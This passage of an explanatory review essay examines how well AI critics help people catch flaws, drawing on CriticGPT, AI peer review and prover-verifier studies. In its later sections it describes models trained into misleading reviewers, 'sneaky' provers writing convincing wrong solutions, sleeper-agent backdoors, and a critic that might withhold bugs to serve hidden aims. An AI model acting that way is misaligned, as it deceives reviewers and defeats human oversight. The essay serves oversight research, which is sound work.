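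Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a different kind of help. Their 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly after searching the web. The agent ran GPT-5, and its errors occurred naturally. The ordinary display showed the agent's final answer, steps and screenshots. The new display added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence.

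Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the checklist. Each figure covers 48 judgements, so the difference is two judgements. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole improvement came from correct answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the checklist.

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 without it, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. With the checklist, they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it.

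The design of the checklist may explain this. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside that requirement. A critique contains objections rather than ticks, so it might not produce the same false confidence. But if a critic finds nothing to object to, reviewers can take its silence as approval, much as they would a tick.

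### AI review in everyday use

The code reviewer that OpenAI trained after CriticGPT now works at a far larger scale than any experiment. By October 2025, according to Trębacz and colleagues, it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company, plus every change proposed inside it. The researchers accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms.

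When the reviewer comments on a change, the programmer alters the code in response 52.7% of the time. That is a respectable figure for a tool that people are free to ignore, but unlike a catch rate, it leaves out the bugs the reviewer missed. It also doesn't show how many of the bugs the reviewer caught a person would have found alone. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer accepted changes have needed bug fixes later, but they give no numbers and don't compare programmers with and without the tool. They call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

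Programmers may not want the safeguard that Tufano and colleagues propose. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two versions of an AI reviewer, one that gave its review at the start and one that waited for questions. They generally preferred to see the review first, but the preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

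Coding agents have increased the number of changes that people have to review, which makes people want AI review. But the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up.

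## Whether results on planted flaws hold for ordinary mistakes

McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on natural bugs as well as inserted ones. They took the natural bugs from ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem.

The researchers used human-written critiques to compare the inserted bugs with the natural ones. The critiques were more often comprehensive for the natural bugs, while the inserted bugs that people caught were more severe. The inserted bugs therefore seem to be a harder test than ordinary mistakes, but this is uncertain because of how the researchers collected the natural bugs.

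### Mistakes that someone had already noticed

A natural bug could enter the test only if a rater had noticed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of ChatGPT's mistakes are conspicuous and half are obscure, and that a rater notices 80% of the conspicuous ones and 20% of the obscure ones. Raters then notice half of all the mistakes, and 80% of those they notice are conspicuous. A second person with the same abilities who reviews only the noticed mistakes will catch

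$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$$

of them, although the same person would catch only 50% of everything ChatGPT gets wrong.

The comparison therefore shows that inserted bugs are harder than the natural bugs people notice. It is unknown how they compare with the natural bugs people miss, which are the ones reviewers most need a critic to find.

The same selection makes it hard to tell why the critics' lead shrank. Graders preferred the models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. CriticGPT kept a smaller lead on natural bugs, where graders preferred its critiques 62.8% of the time. Some of its skill may not have carried over, or people may have done better because others like them had already found these bugs.

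### What carried over from training

Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on natural bugs, as well as on inserted ones. This suggests that inserted bugs taught CriticGPT more than how to recognise contractors' tricks. GPT-4 graded this comparison instead of people, so the size of the effect is less certain than the main results. Training on inserted bugs may also have helped because having a record of each bug made rankings clearer, not because contractors' bugs resemble ChatGPT's.

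A comparison with ChatGPT supports the same conclusion. The ordinary ChatGPT had received much more training than the critics, so McAleese and colleagues trained another version with a setup closer to CriticGPT's. On natural bugs, the critic trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the search that lengthened critiques, missed fewer problems than this version, and a larger share of its claims were true.

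But that critic improved more on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Training encouraged this because a comment on a type of error that contractors seldom planted would seldom help the critic win a ranking and might be false. Suppose one type makes up 2% of the inserted bugs and 20% of the natural ones. If the critic stops mentioning that type, its catch rate falls by at most 2 percentage points in the experiment but by up to 20 in use.

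The search generally improved results on both sets. But critics that hallucinated more problems also tended to catch more bugs of both kinds. Some of the agreement between the two sets may therefore reflect how much each critic wrote.

### Answers that had passed as flawless

McAleese and colleagues also looked for mistakes that a person had missed. They gave a large number of ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless to the critic trained only with reinforcement learning. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated supposedly flawless answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

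The two percentages cover different groups of answers, so they don't show that critiques made people four times as likely to find a serious problem. The 24% counts only answers the critic had complained about, while the 6% counts flawless answers in general. The paper does not say what share of all the answers the critic complained about. If it was a quarter, reviewers with critiques would have found serious problems in 24% of that quarter, or 6% of the total, the same as reviewers found without critiques. If it was half, they would have found problems in 12% of the total.

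The contractors may also have accepted some false complaints, since these answers had no recorded flaw to check the complaints against. A fairer test would use only answers the critic had complained about and show the complaint to half of the reviewers. Adding some false complaints would show how readily reviewers accept them.

The result is still encouraging in one respect. The critic was trained on Python programs, and most of the answers did not involve code, yet it found hundreds of problems that reviewers considered serious. OpenAI had been using this data as examples of good answers.

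### Artificial faults in software testing

Software engineers have studied a similar question for decades, with automatic tests in place of human reviewers. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught.

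Success against mutants seems somewhat connected to real faults. Fraser and Just (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, analysed almost 15 million mutants together with past fixes of serious faults. They found evidence that mutants are coupled with real faults, meaning that a test written to catch the mutant could also have caught the fault. Mutation testing of the changes that introduced these faults would have shown developers a mutant that their tests missed. Developers who used the method also wrote more tests, and their tests missed fewer mutants over time.

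Faults that people plant by hand may behave differently from ordinary mistakes. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises earlier research that compared mutants, real faults and hand-planted faults. That research found that hand-planted faults can make a set of tests look worse at catching faults than it is. Similarly, the bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted were harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in the comparison.

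*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports less favourable evidence on artificial faults from Papadakis and colleagues, who found that, across many sets of tests, mutation score was only weakly related to detection of real faults once they controlled for the number of tests. A larger set catches more mutants and more real faults simply because it contains more tests, so the two catch rates can rise together even if mutants are a poor guide to real faults. Anyone comparing critics has to rule out the same explanation by comparing critiques of similar length or with similar numbers of false claims.

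The finding about coupled faults is also hard to apply to critiques. A test written for one mutant can also catch other faults, because any fault that changes the result it checks can make it fail. A critique describes one problem in one program, so it doesn't help catch others. The critic's ability to find flaws has to carry over instead, and experience with mutants provides little evidence about whether it does.

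### Recent tests with planted errors

Researchers now plant errors in much longer work than the programs CriticGPT reviewed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, choosing from 62 types that ranged from statistical mistakes to unsupported claims about causes. No human reviewers took part. The best AI system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

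For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. For example, Litvak removed from one paper the disclosures about preregistration (recording a study's plan in advance) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers reported only the measures that gave them a good result.

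*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes. It tested five kinds of remedy, and none made the models' detection of omissions usable. People may not share this weakness. The paper cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. If that pattern holds more widely, looking for missing information is one of the more useful things a human reviewer can do after reading a model's critiques.

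The figure of 71 errors does not measure the share of real errors that GPT-5.5 would catch. Models quickly reached the top of the scale on Litvak's first set of errors, so Litvak made harder ones. The final score therefore depends on the difficulty Litvak settled on as well as on how good the systems are. Litvak also planted errors evenly across categories, though some kinds are presumably much more common than others in published papers. Litvak says the benchmark's most important limitation is that it is unknown how well the planted errors match natural ones.

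Litvak suggests using the catch rate for each type of planted error to estimate how common that type is in real papers. If systems catch only 10% of the planted errors of some type, one would assume real papers contain ten such errors for every one the systems report. The method applies Mills's error-seeding formula separately to each type, so it is accurate only if planted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to catch. It also fails for any type that no system catches, because the formula would divide by a catch rate of zero.

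The mix of error types matters because catch rates can vary widely between them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers. In the astrophysics papers, a system built on Claude Code caught 26.7% of the citation errors and 91.1% of another type of error. Its average across types was 61%, but the average would have been much lower if most of the errors had been citation errors. In the machine learning papers, the same system caught 60% of the citation errors.

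Most systems caught more errors as the errors became more blatant, but their ranking was essentially the same at every level of severity. A developer could therefore use such a test to choose between systems with some confidence, even without knowing how severe the errors in real work will be. The ranking did vary across types of error, since the system that did best on citations in astrophysics lost that lead in machine learning.

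### Making planted flaws more realistic

In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent insert bugs into machine learning projects. A language model rated nearly half of the bugs 4 or 5 out of 5 for realism, and an expert considered 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs plausible in production code. The models that tried to repair the projects did worst on the bugs rated most realistic. These bugs were typically poor but believable design choices, such as discarding too many negative examples from the training data. They made results worse on a particular dataset without breaking any rule visible in the code.

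This suggests that a test full of unrealistic bugs would overstate how well models handle real ones, at least when the task is repair. But even plausible bugs can appear in different proportions than in real projects. The expert judged whether each bug could occur in real projects, not how often it does, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the set was representative.

In the repair experiment by Sonwane and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse on an agent's accidental bugs than on its deliberate ones, though GPT-4o did not. Natural bugs thus looked easier than planted ones in OpenAI's study but harder for Claude in this one. One likely reason is that the two groups selected natural bugs differently. OpenAI used bugs that a rater had noticed, whereas Sonwane and colleagues kept accidental bugs that broke an existing test, whether or not a person would have noticed them.

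Comparing accuracy on planted and natural flaws doesn't give a simple way to adjust results on planted flaws, because the subject and how the material was selected can matter as much as where a flaw came from. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five collections of correct and flawed work. In some, a model or an expert introduced the flaws, while in others the flaws were a model's own mistakes. Human experts correctly judged 98.4% of short programs, half of which contained planted bugs. A clinician correctly judged only 57.7% of GPT-4's answers to medical questions, where the mistakes were natural, but the researchers had chosen questions that were difficult for GPT-4. The flaws were also natural in arguments about surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban, where experts judged single sentences with around 90% accuracy.

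The medical collection also shows why hard natural flaws are difficult to study. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two reviewing clinicians chose the official answer. The clinicians or the official answer may have been wrong, or British and American practice may have differed. Recchia and colleagues marked these questions as unreliable and excluded them from the results, along with sentences on which their experts disagreed, about 18% of those in the arguments. This was sensible, but it removed many of the cases where a reviewer would most need help. Researchers who plant errors can keep such cases because they have a record of the change, even if experts cannot agree about the rest of the work.

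### AI reviews of real papers

Another way to study natural flaws is to have experts judge each criticism a model makes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from three AI systems, which could make at most five criticisms per paper.

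| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI systems made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often about something important. No human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and scientists judged 81.8% of those correct. This is good evidence that models can find ordinary mistakes that experts overlook, although nobody checked whether reading the AI reviews made people better at reviewing.

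Such a study cannot give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the papers contain. The nearest substitute is the share of human reviewers' criticisms that the AI systems also made. Together, the three systems made 46.3% of these criticisms, and 59.2% of those judged correct, significant and well supported. Both are far below the 93 of 100 planted errors that Litvak's systems caught together. The limit of five criticisms per paper accounts for some of the difference, as does Litvak's use of more systems. Overlap between human reviewers was also low. One human reviewer made about 26% of another's criticisms, close to the 27% or so that one AI system made.

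Judging natural flaws also requires opinions that a planted-error experiment can avoid. When two scientists assessed the same criticism, they disagreed about its correctness in 14% of cases and about its significance in 40%.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports both a survey and a planted-error test of the same AI reviewer. The AI reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, and the organisers surveyed authors and committee members about the results. The researchers also tested it on 783 errors that a language model had planted in papers from the previous year. It caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single prompt.

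The planted errors revealed much the same strengths and weaknesses that people noticed in real use. The AI reviewer caught 76% of the planted errors of technical correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. In the survey, the AI reviews had their largest advantage over human ones in identifying technical errors, and the most frequent complaint in written comments was that they judged novelty and significance poorly. The 64% figure itself, however, may not hold for ordinary mistakes.

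The survey was voluntary and respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, so enthusiasm or hostility towards it could have affected their answers. They also reported problems that a catch rate doesn't measure, rating the AI reviews as more likely than human ones to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said that its review had changed their view of the paper.

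### When flaws are rare

A critic that catches natural and planted flaws equally well can still be much less useful in ordinary work. Every program in OpenAI's two test sets contained a known bug. Many ordinary programs have no serious bugs, so a critic's false alarms can outnumber its correct warnings.

Let $r$ be the share of items that are flawed, $c$ the share of flawed items about which the critic gives a correct warning, and $a$ the share of sound items about which it gives a warning anyway. The chance that a warning is right is

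$$\frac{c\,r}{c\,r + a\,(1-r)}$$

The table shows the results for 1,000 items if the critic catches 80% of flawed items and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones.

| Flawed items | Correct warnings | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| 100 | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| 10 | 8 | 297 | 2.6% |

The critic is equally accurate in all three rows. In the first row, a reviewer who investigates a warning will usually find a flaw. In the last, the reviewer must investigate about 38 warnings for each real flaw. In the earlier example of OpenAI's rule for useful comments, where fixing a bug promptly saved an hour, a warning was worth giving if it had at least a 21% chance of being right. The critic's warnings barely meet that threshold when one item in ten is flawed, and fall far below it when one in a hundred is.

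In the last row, even a perfect catch rate would raise the share of correct warnings only to about 3.3%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If a critic caught only 40% of the flawed items but raised false alarms about 1% of the sound ones, about 29% of its warnings would be correct. A developer could move in that direction by showing reviewers only the most promising critiques. When McAleese and colleagues prioritised answers whose critiques had high reward scores, they found problems more often and saw fewer hallucinated ones.

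How common flaws are depends on what counts as one. Almost any scientific paper has some weakness worth mentioning, which helps explain how AI reviewers of real papers could be correct more than 80% of the time. An error that invalidates a paper's main result is much less common, so a critic that warns only of such errors faces a harder task.

The same reasoning applies to the experiment on supposedly flawless answers. Suppose that 6% of those answers had a serious problem, and that the 24% of complaints that contractors accepted were all correct. A complaint would then have raised the odds of a serious problem about fivefold, from 6:94 to 24:76. But unaided reviewers probably missed some problems. If 15% of the answers had one, a complaint would have raised the odds by a factor of only 1.8. If 24% did, the complaints would have been no better than picking answers at random.

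How rare flaws are can also change how reviewers behave, since people who expect flaws may search harder for them. While collecting their medical data, Recchia and colleagues began telling clinicians that the model answered only 20% of these questions correctly. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69.1% before this warning to 57.6% afterwards, and the same clinician's agreement with the official answers rose. This is only weak evidence, because the other clinicians showed no such change and the questions differed before and after the warning. But reviewers may be more likely to expect flaws in an experiment where half the work is flawed than after approving fifty sound programs in a row.

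## Whether critiques help against flaws selected to escape notice

Tests on planted flaws and ordinary mistakes don't show how well reviewers would do if a generator presented only the flaws they were likely to miss. A deceptive generator might choose such flaws on purpose, and training can also select for them unintentionally.

### How selection lowers the catch rate

As an invented example, suppose that reviewers with critiques catch 80% of flaws on average, but that some flaws are harder to catch than others. If the probability of catching each flaw follows, for example, a Beta(4,1) distribution, then a fraction $x^4$ of flaws have a catch probability below $x$. About 6% of flaws would have a catch probability below 50%, and one in 10,000 would have a catch probability below 10%.

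A generator now considers $N$ unrelated flaws and uses the one that reviewers are least likely to catch. The chance that all $N$ have a catch probability above $x$ is $(1-x^4)^N$. Integrating this over $x$ gives the expected catch rate:

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^4)^N\,dx = \prod_{k=1}^{N}\frac{k}{k+\frac14}$$

The resulting catch rate is 80% when the generator has one flaw to choose from, 50% when it has 10 and 29% when it has 100. Only the choice of flaw changes, since the reviewers and the critic are equally good in all three cases. Beyond 100 flaws, the generator needs about 16 times as many to choose from each time the catch rate is halved.

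The generator's gain depends on the spread of the catch probabilities as well as their average. The table compares the Beta(4,1) case with two extremes that have the same average. In one, every flaw has an 80% chance of being caught. In the other, reviewers always catch 80% of the possible flaws and never catch the rest.

| Flaws considered | Same chance for every flaw | Beta(4,1) | Always or never caught |
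|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 50% | 11% |
| 100 | 80% | 29% | almost 0% |

In the 2022 experiment on summaries, one person with critiques reviewed each misleading summary. An experiment like that would record about 80% in all three cases. Having several people review each item would help tell the cases apart, but could still miss a rare blind spot. If reviewers never catch 1% of possible flaws, a set of 50 planted flaws has about a 60% chance of containing none of that kind. A generator that considered 100 flaws would find at least one of that kind 63% of the time.

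The calculation assumes that the generator has accurate catch probabilities for every flaw, which is unrealistic. If it identifies the least catchable of 100 flaws only half the time and otherwise picks at random, the catch rate rises from 29% to about 54%.

But selection can work without any knowledge of the reviewers. Suppose training discards the flaws reviewers catch and keeps the others. In the Beta(4,1) case, a flaw that has escaped $m$ independent reviews has an average chance of $4/(5+m)$ of being caught in the next one, which is 67% after one escape, 50% after three and 27% after ten.

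### A test on competition problems

McAleese and colleagues tried critiques on flaws that nobody had planted and that people found hard to recognise. They used problems like those in programming competitions, where a set of tests determines whether a solution is correct. They sampled many solutions from ChatGPT and collected pairs in which one passed the tests and the other failed.

Contractors saw both solutions and had 20 minutes to say which was correct, without running the code. They did much worse on the hardest problems than on the easiest. Their accuracy was slightly higher when they had critiques of both solutions, but the difference was not statistically significant, and McAleese and colleagues describe the results as broadly negative.

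The researchers suspect that an imbalance in computation was the reason. ChatGPT seldom solved problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, so the researchers had to take many samples to find a correct solution, but the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a critic of similar ability that reads a wrong solution once is unlikely to work out what a correct one would look like. It may raise plausible objections to both solutions, which gives the reviewer no reason to prefer either.

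This happened without anyone intending to deceive. The failing programs were ordinary attempts at hard problems, and the researchers selected pairs that people struggled to tell apart. A training process that rewarded programs for getting past the same people could favour similar errors.

The experiment does not show that the critic failed because of how the flaws were selected. It used an early critic without the search that later lengthened CriticGPT's critiques, and the contractors had less time than the roughly 50 minutes they typically spent writing a critique. OpenAI's 2022 work on summaries also suggested that choosing between two answers may be a less sensitive test than naming a flaw. Even so, the results on the competition problems are a reason not to assume that a critic that catches most inserted bugs will help with errors that are hard for both models and people to find.

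### Rewarding answers that get past reviewers

Wen and colleagues studied flaws selected by training itself. Besides the students who reviewed programs, they hired 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. The model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and reviewers had three minutes to decide which was right.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's untimed judgements of similar arguments. The other had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' replies. The code-writing model's reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem.

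The table shows how often reviewers accepted wrong answers. It includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot be due to the model failing different questions.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
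| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students declined to accept about 70% of the wrong programs before the model's training but only 52% afterwards. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students found them harder to read and relied more on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the student's first test. On the reading questions, training made the arguments more consistent and the invented evidence more believable.

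Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers than models trained on the imperfect rewards, and reviewers accepted their wrong answers much less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused much of the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. They corrected the problems in one of the three settings and found no evidence there for the original claims. They do not dispute the general point that training a model on people's approval gives it an incentive to mislead them.

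The criticism matters most for the claim that ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to catch. Reviewers accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers, so the human reviews are still some evidence of what can happen when a model exploits a weak check. But if Chandna and colleagues are right, the size of the increase may not carry over to the models that developers train in practice.

The same doubt applies to the earlier finding that a detector of deliberately written flaws did not work on flaws from the model that Wen and colleagues trained with RLHF. The detector relies on a model's internal activity, which may also explain why it failed. The deliberate flaws came from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions. The trigger may change that model's internal activity, whereas a model rewarded for passing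 two simple tests may have no internal signal that a program is wrong. A critique is about the program itself, so it could still identify the error.

Wen and colleagues did not give reviewers critiques, so they did not measure whether critiques would have helped. Critiques probably would have helped with some of the programs, because a critique that included an input on which the program failed would have given the students a better test than their own.

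### Training a model to write convincing wrong solutions

Wen and colleagues never asked their models for wrong answers, but Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family, called the prover, to solve primary-school maths problems in two roles. They rewarded it for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role.

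The prover wrote several solutions to each problem. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for one solution minus the average for the group. In the sneaky role, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is right} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A solution that was no more convincing than average received −1 whether it was right or wrong, so the prover gained nothing from obvious mistakes. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest convincing errors, then retrained the prover from its starting point.

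The errors became subtler. In an early solution, the prover adds 45 and 90 to get 110, then converts three hours to 150 minutes. In a later problem, two flatmates split the cost of paint to cover 1,150 square feet, and each gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution is right that they must buy whole gallons, but it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they appear to need four gallons instead of three and to owe $100 each instead of $75.

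The researchers also had GPT-4 rate short portions of the solutions. The worst portion of a wrong solution still scored very low, but the average score rose from round to round, meaning that the error occupied a smaller part of the solution.

People's accuracy on the sneaky solutions also fell over the rounds, though it stayed fairly high. This is weak evidence because it comes from a pilot with only ten people, who had a minute for each solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. Their main experiment, with 75 people and nearly 16,000 judgements, did not include sneaky solutions.

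In another version of the training, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. The researchers continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. The reward did not favour wrong answers, but the prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Accuracy generally took longer to fall this far in later rounds, and some of the larger verifiers eventually went 8,000 training steps without such a fall.

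The relative size of the two models also mattered, since a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, although they cannot rule out poor training settings as the cause. If they are right, using the same model as generator and critic, as Saunders and colleagues did, could help the generator predict what the critic will miss. The selection calculation treats that knowledge as the generator's main advantage.

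Another defence, based on training in the helpful role, is to make good work easier to check. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. But the prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a shortfall known as the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to explain the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries this kind of split with small open models. This could leave critics with fewer flaws to find, as long as the explanation matches the solution.

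Neither Wen and colleagues nor Kirchner and colleagues gave their reviewers critiques. More recently, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Redwood Research, tested reviewers who had AI-written audits. They fully identified only 17% of the flaws an expert had freely chosen, but the study had no unaided group, so it doesn't show whether the audits helped.

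### Giving the critic more computation

If the critic failed on competition problems because it had too little computation, an obvious reply is to give it more. McAleese and colleagues did not study this to any significant extent. A simple model shows what it might achieve. If a critic has a probability $q$ of noticing a flaw each time it writes a critique, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $m$ critiques identifies it is

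$$1-(1-q)^m$$

A critic that notices a flaw only 5% of the time would find it at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time. But repeated attempts also produce more false objections. If each critique has a 10% chance of making a false objection to a sound program, 20 critiques will include at least one false objection for 88% of sound programs. More attempts will not help if the critic has no chance of noticing the flaw.

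Extra computation therefore has to go into checking critiques as well as writing them, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. For code, a critic can also run the program, though the critic in the competition experiment only read the programs. If a critic supplies an input and the wrong output it produces, a reviewer can easily confirm the objection, which makes false objections much less of a problem.

Better critics could help more against selected flaws than the rise in the average catch rate suggests. Suppose extra computation raises the average from 80% to 90% by changing the distribution of catch rates across flaws from Beta(4,1) to Beta(9,1). Hard flaws become much rarer, so against a generator that picks the least catchable of 100 flaws, the expected catch rate rises from 29% to 57%. But if reviewers never catch 20% of flaws and always catch the rest, halving the share they never catch also raises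 the average to 90%, and a generator with 100 flaws to choose from will still almost certainly find one that nobody catches.

A generator can use more computation too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites 2025 work on four kinds of oversight game, including one with backdoors in code. At a fixed difference in ability between the two sides, debate worked best of the methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the system under oversight became stronger. A critic's ability and computation matter relative to the generator's, and giving the critic more computation will not keep it ahead if the generator gains more.

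Developers have some control over this balance because they can choose how much computation each side receives and use more of it to critique the most important work. They also need to find only one serious flaw to reject a program, so a generator that plants several is more likely to have its program rejected. This advantage is smaller when one flaw is enough to cause harm, since the generator can then plant only the flaw that is hardest to find.

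### Training models to plant harder flaws

Another reply is Leike's proposal to train models to plant flaws, so that the test includes flaws selected to escape notice. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that their sneaky prover could plant flaws for training critics.

When a planter is trained to fool the verifier, researchers can measure how much training it needs before it finds errors that reliably do so, as well as the catch rate. Kirchner and colleagues trained attackers with three different rewards. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps in the rounds after the first. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three types continued to succeed until the fifth round. The amount of training needed is more informative than a catch rate on a fixed set of flaws, because it shows how much effort an attack takes. It is still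 not a guarantee, since an attacker trained differently might succeed sooner.

The choice of reward also affects whether the planted flaws are useful. When Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that prioritised being wrong over being convincing, the prover's two roles developed such different styles that a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers believe that a verifier trained on such examples learns to recognise the style instead of the errors. When the reward prioritised being convincing, the small model could do little better than guess by the last round. Flaws planted by a model therefore need not come with an obvious telltale style, but experimenters have to check for one.

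This kind of training has two practical difficulties. First, the researchers need an automatic way to tell whether a solution is wrong. That was easy for maths problems with known answers, but it would be much harder for a policy proposal or a long research report. Second, the training requires far more verdicts than people can supply, so a model has to judge solutions in their place. The planter then learns which errors fool the model, and experimenters still have to test whether the same errors fool people.

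For critiques, the model standing in for people would have to represent a reviewer who has read the critic's comments and may accept, reject or ignore them. Experimenters could train a planter against that model, then show the planter's flaws to real reviewers and give half of the reviewers critiques. If critiques raised the catch rate, that would be much stronger evidence than a gain on contractors' bugs. If they did not, the missed flaws would be valuable for training the next critic. Experimenters would then have to retrain the planter against the new critic, because flaws selected to escape the old one might no longer be the hardest to catch.

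## Whether a critic reports the flaws it can recognise

A critic built from the same model as the generator may already have the knowledge the generator used to plant a bug, which is the hope behind training one model to do both jobs. The critic has to find a contractor's bug by reading the program, so the generator's bug could be easier to catch if the critic reports what it recognises.

The shared origin could also give the critic a reason not to report the bug. If the model has aims its developers did not intend, both copies may have them, and the critic might leave the bug out to serve them. A reviewer would see the same critique as if the critic had found nothing.

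For finding a model's unintentional mistakes, it is mostly a disadvantage to use a critic built from the same model. The model often makes a mistake because it lacks some piece of knowledge, and the critic probably lacks it too.

A reviewer can't tell from a missing critique whether the critic failed to recognise the flaw, could not explain it, or withheld it. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure part of this by comparing how well a model recognises flawed work with how well it explains the flaws to a person. The difference between the two is the critique gap.

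### Generating, recognising and explaining on one scale

These abilities are hard to compare directly because one produces a summary, one a yes-or-no verdict and one a comment. Saunders and colleagues instead used each ability to choose between two answers, then compared the quality of the answers chosen.

The generator writes two summaries in answer to the same question. Its ability is the average quality of its summaries, which is the quality a random choice between the two would give on average. To measure recognition, the model acts as a discriminator and estimates the probability that each summary contains a flaw. The researchers keep the summary with the lower probability. To measure explanation, the model writes a critique of each summary, and a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the problem is. The researchers keep the summary with the less severe valid critique.

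People then compare the chosen summary with an ordinary one from the same generator. Suppose the ordinary one is the first of the two. A perfect judge would choose that same summary half the time, which counts as half a win, and would otherwise choose a better one:

$$\tfrac12 \times 50\% + \tfrac12 \times 100\% = 75\%$$

A random choice would win 50% of the time, so useful judges fall between 50% and 75%. In a hypothetical example, if the discriminator's choices won 62% of the time and critique-based choices won 57%, the critique gap would be 5 percentage points.

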